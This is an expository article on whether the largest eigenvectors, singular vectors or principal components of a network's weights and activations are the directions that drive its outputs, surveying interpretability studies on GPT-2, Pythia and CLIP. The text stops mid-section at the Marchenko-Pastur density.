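# Do leading eigenvectors show which connections drive a neural network's decisions?

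## What is being ranked, and what it means to drive a decision

Most layers of a neural network multiply a vector by a matrix and then apply a simple nonlinear function to the result. Linear algebra has several standard ways to split a matrix into directions and give each one a size. The most familiar use eigenvectors or singular vectors. Researchers use these decompositions to compress networks and to look for the parts of a network that account for its behaviour. In both cases, they commonly sort the directions by size and study only the largest few, called the leading directions.

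That habit can explain behaviour only if the largest directions are the ones that most affect the output. This is provably true in some settings, but in others a direction can hold 99% of the variation inside a layer and contribute almost nothing to the variation in the output. Which case applies depends on the matrix used in the calculation and on what its magnitudes measure.

### The parts of a network

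A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In a simple layer they form a matrix $W$, and the layer computes $y = g(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the incoming vector, $b$ is a fixed offset and $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. Activations are the vectors that layers produce for a given input. Because activations change with the input and weights do not, a decomposition of activations depends on the chosen inputs as well as the network, while weights can be decomposed without any data.

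The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix $W_E$ gives each token a starting vector. Every position in the text then has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The readout of an activation is everything between it and the output. For the final vector, the readout is $W_U$ alone. For an earlier vector, it also includes all the later layers.

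Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several heads that work in parallel. Leaving out a constant scale factor, a head adds to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right).$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines how much weight position $i$ gives to each position $j$, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information then moves from $j$ to $i$. Both matrices are square and as wide as the residual stream, but each is the product of two much narrower matrices. The inner dimension of that product is often 64 or 128, which limits the number of directions on which a head can act.

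The other kind of layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which computes $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x)$. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain that each neuron has one vector of incoming weights, which acts as a pattern detector, and one vector of outgoing weights, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation.

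Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix attached to it, would leave the network's behavior unchanged. In theory, then, no single coordinate is special, which is a reason to look for directions instead. In practice, some coordinates do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Inside the MLP, a rotation would change the result because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

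### Three decompositions

An eigenvector of a square matrix $A$ is a direction that $A$ only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so:

$$A v = \lambda v.$$

If $A$ has enough linearly independent eigenvectors to span the space, then $A = Q \Lambda Q^{-1}$, where the columns of $Q$ are those eigenvectors and the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are their eigenvalues. Eigenvectors suit matrices whose outputs are in the same space as their inputs. The clearest case is the state-transition matrix of a recurrent network. The network applies this matrix repeatedly, so $t$ steps multiply the component along an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $\lambda^t$.

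In another case, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to identify attention heads that copy tokens. They took the product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which maps each token a head attends to onto the changes it causes in the logits. A positive eigenvalue of this matrix corresponds to a weighted set of tokens that raise their own logits, which is a rough sign of copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, and reading the weights by hand gave the same impression. Elhage and colleagues note that the test can fail because the matrix can be non-normal, meaning that its eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other. Such a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy.

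The singular value decomposition, or SVD, works for any matrix, square or not:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The input directions $v_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions $u_i$. $W$ acts on a vector by multiplying its component along each $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$, placing the result along $u_i$, and adding these results together. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which $W$ can scale a vector's length. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, but for a non-normal matrix the two sets can differ greatly. Researchers apply the SVD to weight matrices and to the weight change from fine-tuning, which is the fine-tuned matrix minus the original.

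Principal component analysis, or PCA, takes in activations. One collects $n$ activation vectors $h$, computes their mean $\mu$, and forms the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h} (h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top.$$

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $C$ are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its component. An SVD of the centred activations gives the same components. If $H$ has the vectors $h - \mu$ as its columns, then $C = HH^\top/n$, and each variance is a squared singular value of $H$ divided by $n$. When somebody reports "the top singular vectors" of a layer, it is easy to confuse those of $W$, which describe how the weights stretch their inputs, with those of $H$, which describe how the activations vary.

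The spectrum is the full list of eigenvalues or singular values in order of size. If it falls steeply, a few directions account for most of what the decomposition measures. None of the three methods determines the sign of a direction, because $-v$ is an eigenvector whenever $v$ is. Anyone who wants to push a network along a component therefore has to find out separately what effect each sign has.

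### Four quantities called importance

The word "importance" covers at least four measurements in this literature. Gain, the singular value, is how much a weight matrix amplifies a direction. It depends only on the weights, and rescaling neurons can change it without changing any output. Variance is how much the activations vary along a direction from one input to another, so it depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Sensitivity is how much the output changes per unit of change in the activation along a direction. For small changes, it is the length of $Jv$, where $v$ is a unit vector in that direction and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Sensitivity depends on the later layers and on the input where the derivative is taken. Causal effect is how the output changes when an experimenter changes the activation along a direction,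 leaves everything upstream alone, and runs the rest of the network.

Only causal effect matches the ordinary meaning of driving a decision. It also takes the most work to measure, so researchers often use the other three instead.

The case for gain rests on a theorem that Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936. Suppose one may keep only a matrix of rank $k$, meaning one that can be built from $k$ pairs of input and output directions. Then the best choice is the truncated SVD,

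$$W_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

No other matrix of rank $k$ has a smaller sum of squared differences from $W$, entry by entry, and that smallest sum is $\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \sigma_{k+2}^2 + \dots$. This is a strong result and it holds for every matrix. But the error it minimises is an error in the entries of $W$. Take a layer with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

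followed by a rule that answers "yes" when the second output is positive. The best rank-one approximation keeps the 10 and drops the 1. It retains 100/101, or 99%, of the squared size of the matrix, and the second output is now zero for every input, so the rule never answers "yes" again. Keeping the 1 and dropping the 10 would be a terrible approximation of the matrix, and every decision would survive it.

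Even as a measure of how large a layer's output is, gain is incomplete, and it takes two lines to see what is missing. Because the output directions $u_i$ are at right angles and have length one, the squared length of $Wx$ is the sum of the squares of its pieces:

$$\|Wx\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, (v_i^\top x)^2.$$

Averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\; \mathbb{E}\left[(v_i^\top x)^2\right].$$

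The second factor is the input's second moment along $v_i$, which is its variance plus the square of its mean. A direction with gain 10 and a second moment of 0.01 contributes 1 to the total, while a direction with gain 2 and a second moment of 25 contributes 100. Ranking by gain is guaranteed to give the same order as ranking by contribution only when the inputs have the same second moment $m$ in every direction. In that case, the average squared error in the output is $m$ times the squared error in the matrix, so the truncated SVD, which is the best approximation to the matrix at its rank by the Eckart-Young theorem, also reproduces the outputs best. Otherwise, another matrix of the same rank may reproduce the outputs better.

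Transformer activations are much stronger in some directions than in others. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream in the middle layers of ten language models. They attribute this to massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. A normalization step rescales the stream before the weight matrices act on it, so these figures do not apply directly to a layer's inputs, but they leave little reason to assume that the second factor is constant.

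### An example with two directions

Variance has the mirror image of this problem: it is about what arrives at the readout and leaves out what the readout does with it. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated components with mean zero, $h_1$ with variance 100 and $h_2$ with variance 1, and suppose the output is

$$y = 0.01\,h_1 + 3\,h_2.$$

PCA ranks $h_1$ first by a wide margin. A component's contribution to the output variance is its own variance times the square of its readout weight, and ranking by this contribution reverses the order.

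| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | 100 | 1 |
| Share of activation variance | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Readout weight | 0.01 | 3 |
| Output variance | 0.01 | 9 |
| Share of output variance | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Suppose the network decides "yes" when $y$ is positive, and both components follow a normal distribution. If only the first component reaches the readout, the decision matches the original about 51% of the time, barely above chance, compared with about 99% if only the second does.

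Ranking by readout weight alone would fail just as badly on a component with weight 100 and variance 0.000001, which also contributes only 0.01 to the output variance. Ranking by variance times squared weight works in this example. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, proposes the same rule for language models, writing importance as variance times sensitivity. The rule is exact for a linear readout and uncorrelated components if sensitivity means the squared readout weight. Past a nonlinear layer, sensitivity depends on the input and the size of the perturbation, so the product is an approximation that has to be checked by intervening.

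### Ablation, keeping only some directions, and steering

There are three common ways to intervene, and they can give different answers about the same direction. With $v$ of length one, they are:

- **Ablation** removes the component along $v$ or replaces it with a neutral value, as in $h' = h - \left(v^\top (h - \mu)\right) v$, which sets it to its average.
- **Keeping only** a set of directions, the columns of $P$, discards the variation along all the others: $h' = \mu + PP^\top (h - \mu)$.
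- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction: $h' = h + \alpha v$.

The result of an ablation can depend heavily on the neutral value chosen. Ferrando and colleagues list zero, the mean over other inputs, and the value from a single other input (a resample ablation), and warn that zeros and random noise can put the network into states that never occur in normal use. In the two-direction example, suppose $h_1$ has a mean of 500 and a fixed offset in the readout cancels the mean's contribution. Setting $h_1$ to its mean changes almost nothing, but setting it to zero shifts every output by 5, which is more than the output's standard deviation of 3 and makes a nearly irrelevant component look decisive.

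Ablating a large component can have very little effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an example from Braun and colleagues (2024). At one place in a language model, resample ablation of the highest-variance direction had no functional effect after the first token position. An average over all positions could easily have hidden this pattern.

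Ablating a direction tests whether the network needs it, while keeping only that direction tests whether it is enough. The results differ whenever directions back each other up or work together. If two directions carry the same signal and the readout can use either, ablating one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary until both are ablated. If the output depends on the product of two components, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. In real networks, later parts sometimes compensate for an ablation, which Ferrando and colleagues call self-repair. The measured effect then understates what the direction was doing before the ablation.

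Salfati ran the keep-only test on GPT-2, a small 2019 language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The intact model scored 47. Keeping only the first 8 principal components (about 95% of the variance) in blocks 3 to 8 raised perplexity to 3,441. It was 524 with 64 components (99% of the variance) and still 145 with 256 components (99.9%).

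So the leading components are far from sufficient in this model. A keep-only test cannot establish Salfati's stronger conclusion that high-variance directions are not the computationally important ones, because it never removes those directions. The paper's formula, which multiplies sensitivity by variance, does not explain the collapse either. When Salfati pushed the activations slightly along each component, the sensitivity was about the same for all 768, so the formula ranks the high-variance leading components as the most important. More likely, the last few percent of variance, spread over hundreds of directions, holds much of what distinguishes one context from another, and the effect of small pushes is a poor guide to the effect of discarding all of it at once.

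Steering can also mislead, because its effect depends on the size of the push. In the two-direction example, adding 1 to $h_2$ moves the output by 3. Adding 300 to $h_1$ moves it by the same amount, but 300 is 30 standard deviations, far outside the component's normal range. With a large enough multiplier, any direction that affects the readout at all will appear to control the output. A fair comparison therefore uses the same size of push for every direction, measured either in absolute terms or relative to each direction's natural spread.

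*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 report on Anthropic's Claude models, compares the variance in parts of a vector with their effect on the model's output. The researchers split the vector by which a model represents a concept into a combination of a few directions and a remainder. They chose directions that, by their average Jacobian, make the model more likely to produce particular words. This combination held a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and exchanged its choice for another item by swapping one part or the other, with every change scaled to the same size. Swapping the small part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Some advantage was to be expected, since the researchers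 had picked those directions for their effect on words and the task was to name a word, but ranking the two parts by variance would still have put them in the wrong order.

Researchers also need to state how they measure a change in the output. They may report a difference in logits, a difference in probability, or the distance between two whole probability distributions. A decision is coarser than any of these measures. If a network's first answer leads its second by 4 logits, an ablation that cuts the margin to 1 has a large effect but leaves the answer unchanged. On another input, where the margin is only 0.1 logits, a much smaller effect can change the answer.

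### When eigenvalues are nearly equal

All of this assumes that the directions themselves are well defined, and sometimes they are not. In the 2-by-2 identity matrix both eigenvalues are 1 and every direction is an eigenvector. Now change it slightly, in two different ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.001 \\ 0.001 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.001 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.999 \end{pmatrix}.$$

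Both matrices have the eigenvalues 1.001 and 0.999. The eigenvectors of the first lie along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, at 45 degrees to the axes, while those of the second lie on the axes. A change of one part in a thousand is therefore enough to turn the eigenvectors by 45 degrees. If the eigenvalues had been 2 and 1, the same 0.001 off the diagonal would have turned them by about 0.06 degrees.

The general statement is the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970. If one adds an error matrix $E$ to a symmetric matrix, the angle $\theta$ between the old eigenvector and the new one satisfies

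$$\sin\theta \le c\,\frac{\|E\|}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the eigenvalue in question and its neighbours, and $c$ is a small constant that depends on how one measures the gap. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) offers a way to think about this, with the error as noise and the gap as the strength of the signal.

In PCA, the error comes from a limited sample. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) states that the result can be trusted if the sample covariance is close to the true one and the relevant eigenvalues are well separated. Suppose the true variances along two directions are 1.00 and 0.98, and a researcher estimates the covariance from 1,000 independent activations. The typical error in the off-diagonal entry is about 0.03, which is more than the gap of 0.02, so the estimated components can easily be tens of degrees away from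 the true ones. In the models that Delisle and Tan studied, by contrast, the first component has a much larger variance than the rest, so its direction is very stable, whatever its causal effect may be.

Singular vectors behave the same way. When two singular values are equal, rotating the two input directions within their plane and the two output directions to match gives another valid SVD of the same matrix. The matrix still determines the plane that each pair spans. When singular values are nearly equal, a different sample or a little more training might have changed the individual directions, so ablating the whole group at once is a better-defined experiment than ablating one direction.

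## Why a singular vector of a weight matrix might be a feature

In interpretability research, a feature is a direction in the activations that represents a recognisable property of the input, such as "this text is about fire", and that the network uses. If the singular vectors of a weight matrix were features, the SVD would reveal what a network represents with very little compute, because it needs no data. The definition of the SVD does not mention features, so any match between singular vectors and features would come from training.

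There is fairly good evidence that singular vectors are meaningful, at least in some layers. The evidence is much weaker for the separate claim that a large singular value makes a direction decisive for the output.

### Reading a direction through the vocabulary

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, working at the company Conjecture, described a simple procedure for language models. Take a matrix that writes to the residual stream, such as the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ of an attention head, and compute its SVD. Each output direction $u_i$ is as wide as the residual stream, so one can multiply it by the unembedding matrix as if it were a final activation:

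$$t_i = W_U\, u_i.$$

The next step is to list the tokens with the highest scores. For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, such as the MLP's $W_{\text{in}}$, the scores use the input directions $v_i$ instead of $u_i$. The lowest-scoring tokens are also worth checking, because an SVD does not fix the sign of a singular vector.

In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the lists were often coherent, while those from random matrices were not. One head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in that layer had a direction with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Millidge and Black estimated that 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers were highly interpretable.

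For a more careful count, they labelled 40 directions of $W_{\text{in}}$ in each layer by hand, 960 in total, and accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted a single theme. Most directions had no clear theme up to about layer 5, but the share accepted rose with depth. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions in the MLPs of three sizes of GPT-2, and it found themes for 40 to 50% of them in some layers and 80 to 90% in others. In the hand labelling, the first direction was often rejected, the next ones were accepted most often, and the share fell after that. GPT-3 found themes about equally often at every rank, but it also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists.

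The procedure assumes that a direction affects the output almost directly, which is a reasonable approximation only near the end of the network. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this approximation in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model. They took directions from SVDs of blocks of columns, added each one to the residual stream, and compared the actual change in the logits with the change that the vocabulary projection predicts. For directions from the MLP output matrices, the rank correlation was close to zero in the first six layers and about 0.91 in the last. A list from an early layer may therefore be incoherent because the projection is a poor way to read the direction, and even a coherent list is weak evidence of what the direction does.

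Millidge and Black also ran an editing test. To delete a direction from a matrix, one subtracts its term from the sum:

$$\hat W = W - \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

On a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire", deleting the fire direction of one head lowered the log-probability of that word much more than deleting other directions of the same head. Deleting the ice direction raised it. The labels matched the sign of the causal effect, which is better evidence than a coherent word list. But the effects were small, and deleting one direction from a single head or MLP was rarely enough to change what the model did. The proposed explanation is that the same processing is spread over many parts of the network.

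### MLP units and image concepts

Xue and Andrzejak (2026) apply the same idea to the MLPs of GPT-2 models in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*. They call each term $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ a detector-effector unit. The detector $v_i$ matches a pattern in the incoming vector, and the strength of the match determines how much of the effector $u_i$ the matrix adds to its output. They score each unit by its contribution to the prediction of a chosen token. A small set of the highest-scoring units can recover that prediction.

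That result alone does not make singular vectors special. For any set of output directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ that have length one, are at right angles and span the output space, the matrix splits exactly as

$$W = \sum_i b_i\, (b_i^\top W),$$

and one can score these pieces in the same way. The obvious control is a random choice of $b_i$. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, ran it on an MLP output matrix of GPT-2 Small, next to the exact SVD and their own method, which approximates the matrix by a product of two sparse ones. The SVD and the random basis both needed more connections than the sparse factors to preserve the same behaviour. But each unit of either exact decomposition generally touches all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs, so counting connections favours the sparse factors heavily, and it is a poor test of whether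 the singular basis beats the random one.

CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one shared space, offers a more direct way to interpret directions, because one can compare a direction in its image encoder with the vector for a phrase. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) studied the rank-64 output-value matrix of every head in the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model. They approximated each output direction by a weighted sum of the vectors for a few phrases from a large dictionary, using an algorithm that prefers phrases similar to those it has already chosen. The phrases for one head's leading direction were "pink red", "red telephone" and other reds, and those for another head's leading direction described winter scenes. The phrases for a lower-ranked direction in a third head were about beaches and surfing.

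These lists are neat partly because the algorithm favors similar phrases. Two further tests avoid this problem. In the first, Gentile and colleagues replaced the singular vectors of the last layer with approximations built from the phrases. Classification accuracy hardly fell, so the phrases had captured most of what mattered for that task. In the second, they edited the model on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against backgrounds that do not match their habitats. They used a language model to find the directions whose phrases described backgrounds, then set the singular values of those directions to zero.

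| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control rules out the possibility that arbitrary damage of this extent would have helped. Amplifying directions that matched a task and damping the rest helped much less, by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three other datasets. In both edits, the researchers chose directions by their meaning, not their singular values.

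### Why training might line them up

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer an explanation for why any of this works. They study the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$, which determines where a head attends, in a toy model whose features are known. A token in this model is a sum of features,

$$r = \sum_i f_i\, w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero if the feature is absent. The training loss has two parts. One penalises errors in recovering the strengths from the token, which keeps the feature directions from overlapping too much. The other concerns an attention head, which compares a query token $r$ with several key tokens $s$ by the score $r^\top W_{QK}\, s$ and turns the scores into attention by a softmax. The researchers specify the target score as

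$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, f_i^{(r)} f_j^{(s)},$$

so that $T_{ij}$ is the amount by which the score should rise when feature $i$ is in the query and feature $j$ is in the key. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together.

The simplest run had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and only $T_{01}$ was nonzero. After training, $W_{QK}$ had a single large singular value. The corresponding singular vectors lay along $w_0$ on the query side and $w_1$ on the key side.

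The reason is that $w_0^\top W_{QK}\, w_1$ has to be large while $w_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_1$ stays small for every other feature $i$. Both requirements pull the vector $W_{QK}\, w_1$ towards $w_0$. By the same argument, they pull $W_{QK}^\top w_0$ towards $w_1$. Applying the two maps in succession brings $w_1$ back to its own direction:

$$W_{QK}^\top W_{QK}\, w_1 \approx c\, w_1.$$

A vector with this property is an eigenvector of $W_{QK}^\top W_{QK}$, and those eigenvectors are the key-side singular vectors of $W_{QK}$.

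Franco and colleagues prove a version of this for fixed features, when only the head learns and only one pair matters. Call the query features $x_i$ and the key features $y_i$, all of length one, with $(x_1, y_1)$ as the pair that matters, and let $\Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\Sigma_Y = \sum_i y_i y_i^\top$. Their Theorem 1 gives the unique best head,

$$W_{QK}^* = \alpha\, (\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1)(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1)^\top,$$

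where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors point along $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$, which are the two features after a correction for their overlap with all the others.

Theorem 2 covers isotropic features, which spread out evenly over all directions, so that $\Sigma_X = aI$ and $\Sigma_Y = bI$. The correction is then only a rescaling, so the best head is $\frac{\alpha}{ab}\, x_1 y_1^\top$, and its singular vectors align exactly with $x_1$ and $y_1$.

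Theorem 3 allows some unevenness. With $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, write $\Sigma_X = \frac{N}{D}(I + E_X)$ and $\Sigma_Y = \frac{N}{D}(I + E_Y)$, and let $\|E\|$ be the largest singular value of $E$. If both are below one half, the angle $\theta$ between each leading singular vector and its feature satisfies

$$\sin\theta < \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}, \qquad \tau = 4\|E_X\|\|E_Y\| + 2\|E_X\| + 2\|E_Y\|,$$

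as long as $\tau < 1$. This is a loose guarantee. With $\|E_X\| = \|E_Y\| = 0.1$ it allows an angle of 52 degrees, which is hardly alignment. The formula in Theorem 1 leads directly to a much better bound, $\sin\theta \le \|E_X\|$ on the query side and the same with $E_Y$ on the key side, or about 6 degrees in this example.

Real transformers may be far from isotropic. Delisle and Tan found that one component can hold most of the variance in the residual stream. Their finding concerns activations, not features, but it is some reason to doubt that the features are isotropic. If the features are very uneven, $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ can point far from $x_1$. The singular vector would then still be the right direction for detecting the feature, but the network would store the feature along a different direction. Labelling the singular vector by comparing it with known concepts could therefore give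 the wrong label.

When a head has several feature pairs, its singular vectors may not be able to line up with all the features, because singular vectors are at right angles to each other and 100 features in 50 dimensions cannot all be. Franco and colleagues tested this case with 20 pairs that mattered, whose target scores declined steadily from 26 to 7. All 40 of those features lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. This was possible because the 40 features also turned, until they were at right angles to the rest. If that separation was complete, the other 60 had to share the remaining 10 dimensions. A fourth theorem shows that, for a fixed head and two feature pairs, a penalty on overlap makes features turn to right angles whenever doing so doesn't reduce attention accuracy. In a run with four pairs, the singular vectors tended to move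 first and the features followed, beginning with the pair that had the highest target.

Alignment held under many changes to the set-up, but it mostly failed when features were rare. When each feature appeared in only 2% of tokens, just one of four pairs lined up, because the two features in a pair seldom occurred together. Many real concepts are rarer than that, although language models also train on far more data than a toy model does.

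### Looking for the same pattern in real heads

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of their theory. Any attention score splits into one term per singular value:

$$r^\top W_{QK}\, s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (r^\top u_k)(v_k^\top s).$$

If singular vectors line up with features, and a head attends to a token because of a few features, then a few terms in the sum should supply nearly all of the attention score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) had already reported this pattern in GPT-2 Small. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the later tests use the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

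The main test used Pythia-160M, a small language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. The prompt mentions Simon and Andrew and stops just before naming the person Simon gives a basketball to. Earlier research had identified a dozen heads that help the model answer "Andrew". At the start of training, the scores of these heads were spread over many singular directions. By the end, one to four directions were typically enough to make up the whole score, though some heads remained much less sparse. A matrix with only a few large singular values could produce the same pattern regardless of its singular vectors, so the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values, and the sparsity disappeared. Most of the heads they examined in GPT-2 also needed only a few directions.

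The rotation control is convincing evidence that the tokens line up with particular singular vectors, but weaker evidence that those vectors are features. A direction that many features have in common would pass the same test, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may be of this kind. The count of terms can also overstate sparsity, because it is the size of the smallest set that reaches the total. Terms of 10, 5, −6 and −7 sum to 2, so they would count as needing one term. A second measure, based on absolute sizes, avoids this problem and also showed increasing sparsity during training. All the Pythia results come from a single prompt. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) learned masks over singular directions and reached a compatible conclusion, that a single head or MLP can contain several independent computations along different directions.

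### More features than directions

The most serious objection to treating singular vectors as a list of features is that there may be too few of them. An SVD has no more nonzero terms than the rank of the matrix, which is at most 64 for an attention head in GPT-2, and the directions are all at right angles to each other. Many researchers believe that networks store far more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. The feature directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm as long as few features are active at once. An SVD cannot list all the features in such a network, and some of the directions it does list may be mixtures of features.

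Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are enough to show how:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Suppose a matrix copies the first feature with weight 2 and the other two with weight 1:

$$W = 2\,w_1 w_1^\top + w_2 w_2^\top + w_3 w_3^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

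The leading singular vector is $w_1$. The other is $(0, 1)$, which is 30 degrees from both $w_2$ and $-w_3$. Someone who projected it onto the vocabulary would find the words for $w_2$ at one end and the words for $w_3$ at the other, and might report a single feature with two opposite poles. The fire-and-ice direction in GPT-2 could be an example of this. If all three weights were equal, $W$ would be 1.5 times the identity, and every direction in the plane would be a singular vector.

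Franco and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their toy head more pairs than it had dimensions. They tried up to 10 pairs with 5 dimensions and up to 20 pairs with 10. The pairs with the highest targets kept their own singular vectors, while nearly all those with the lowest targets shared the smallest. A head like this cannot distinguish pairs that share a singular vector, and it may respond when the query contains a feature from one pair and the key a feature from another. Most of its singular vectors still represented one feature each.

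The objection matters more if a matrix handles many features across all the text it processes. The one to four terms per head in Pythia don't measure that total, because another prompt may use different directions. Millidge and Black had the impression that MLP matrices cover many more unrelated topics than heads do, which makes crowding more likely there. However, the individual directions they looked at were mostly coherent. A method like that of Yan and colleagues at least removes the restriction to right angles, because the columns of a sparse factor don't have to be perpendicular.

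### What a large singular value adds

The top direction, which has the largest singular value, is often the least clear, so size is not a reliable guide to meaning. In GPT-2 Medium, the first singular vector of a matrix usually gave only a list of the most common or the rarest tokens. Davis Brown described the same pattern in VGG-16, an image classifier, where the top direction tended to encode a texture like fur or hair that many classes share. A plausible reason is that almost every training example strengthens a direction that is useful on almost every input. Such a direction helps the network, as word frequency helps to predict the next word, but it does little to explain why the network gave one answer rather than another. The red and winter directions in CLIP are exceptions, since each was the largest in its head.

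Manvi and Tajreen's experiments show that large singular values went with large outputs in the MLP output matrix of layer 12, although they conclude that a single SVD is a poor summary of what the layer writes. They measured what share of the layer's squared output lies along each direction on real text, above the share for a random direction. The leading singular vectors of the whole matrix averaged 1.5%, against 12.2% for singular vectors from separate blocks of columns. But the output directions of a single SVD are at right angles, so their shares cannot add up to more than 100%, and with the 36 directions of the default setting the average cannot exceed 2.8%. Directions from different blocks can point almost the same way and count the same output repeatedly, and their shares add up to 439%. The 36 leading directions of the whole matrix together account for about 54% of the layer's squared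 output. This measurement does not show whether those outputs changed any predictions.

In the toy model of Franco and colleagues, the ranking by singular value matches the ranking by importance because the researchers' target scores determine both. This match did not hold in Pythia, where the largest contributions to a head's attention score often came from directions with some of its smallest singular values. This can happen because, in the formula for the score, a strong match between the input and the directions can make up for a small singular value, as it can with the size of a layer's output.

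## Do the largest singular values matter most?

The most direct way to test a ranking by singular value is to delete some of a matrix's singular values and run the network without them. Several groups have done this with language models. Deleting the largest usually does a lot of damage, as expected, but deleting the smallest can do more damage than deleting those in the middle.

### What an untrained matrix looks like

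Before training, the weights are random numbers, and a random matrix already has larger and smaller singular values. A falling spectrum is therefore no evidence that training concentrated anything in the leading directions. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, use the spectrum of a random matrix as their baseline. Take an $m \times n$ matrix with $m \le n$, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between

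$$\sigma_{-} = s\,(\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{m}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma_{+} = s\,(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{m}),$$

and the Marchenko-Pastur law of 1967 gives their density between these edges:

$$p(\sigma) = \frac{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 - \sigma^2)(\sigma^2 - \sigma_-^2)}}{\pi\, m\, s^2\, \sigma}.$$

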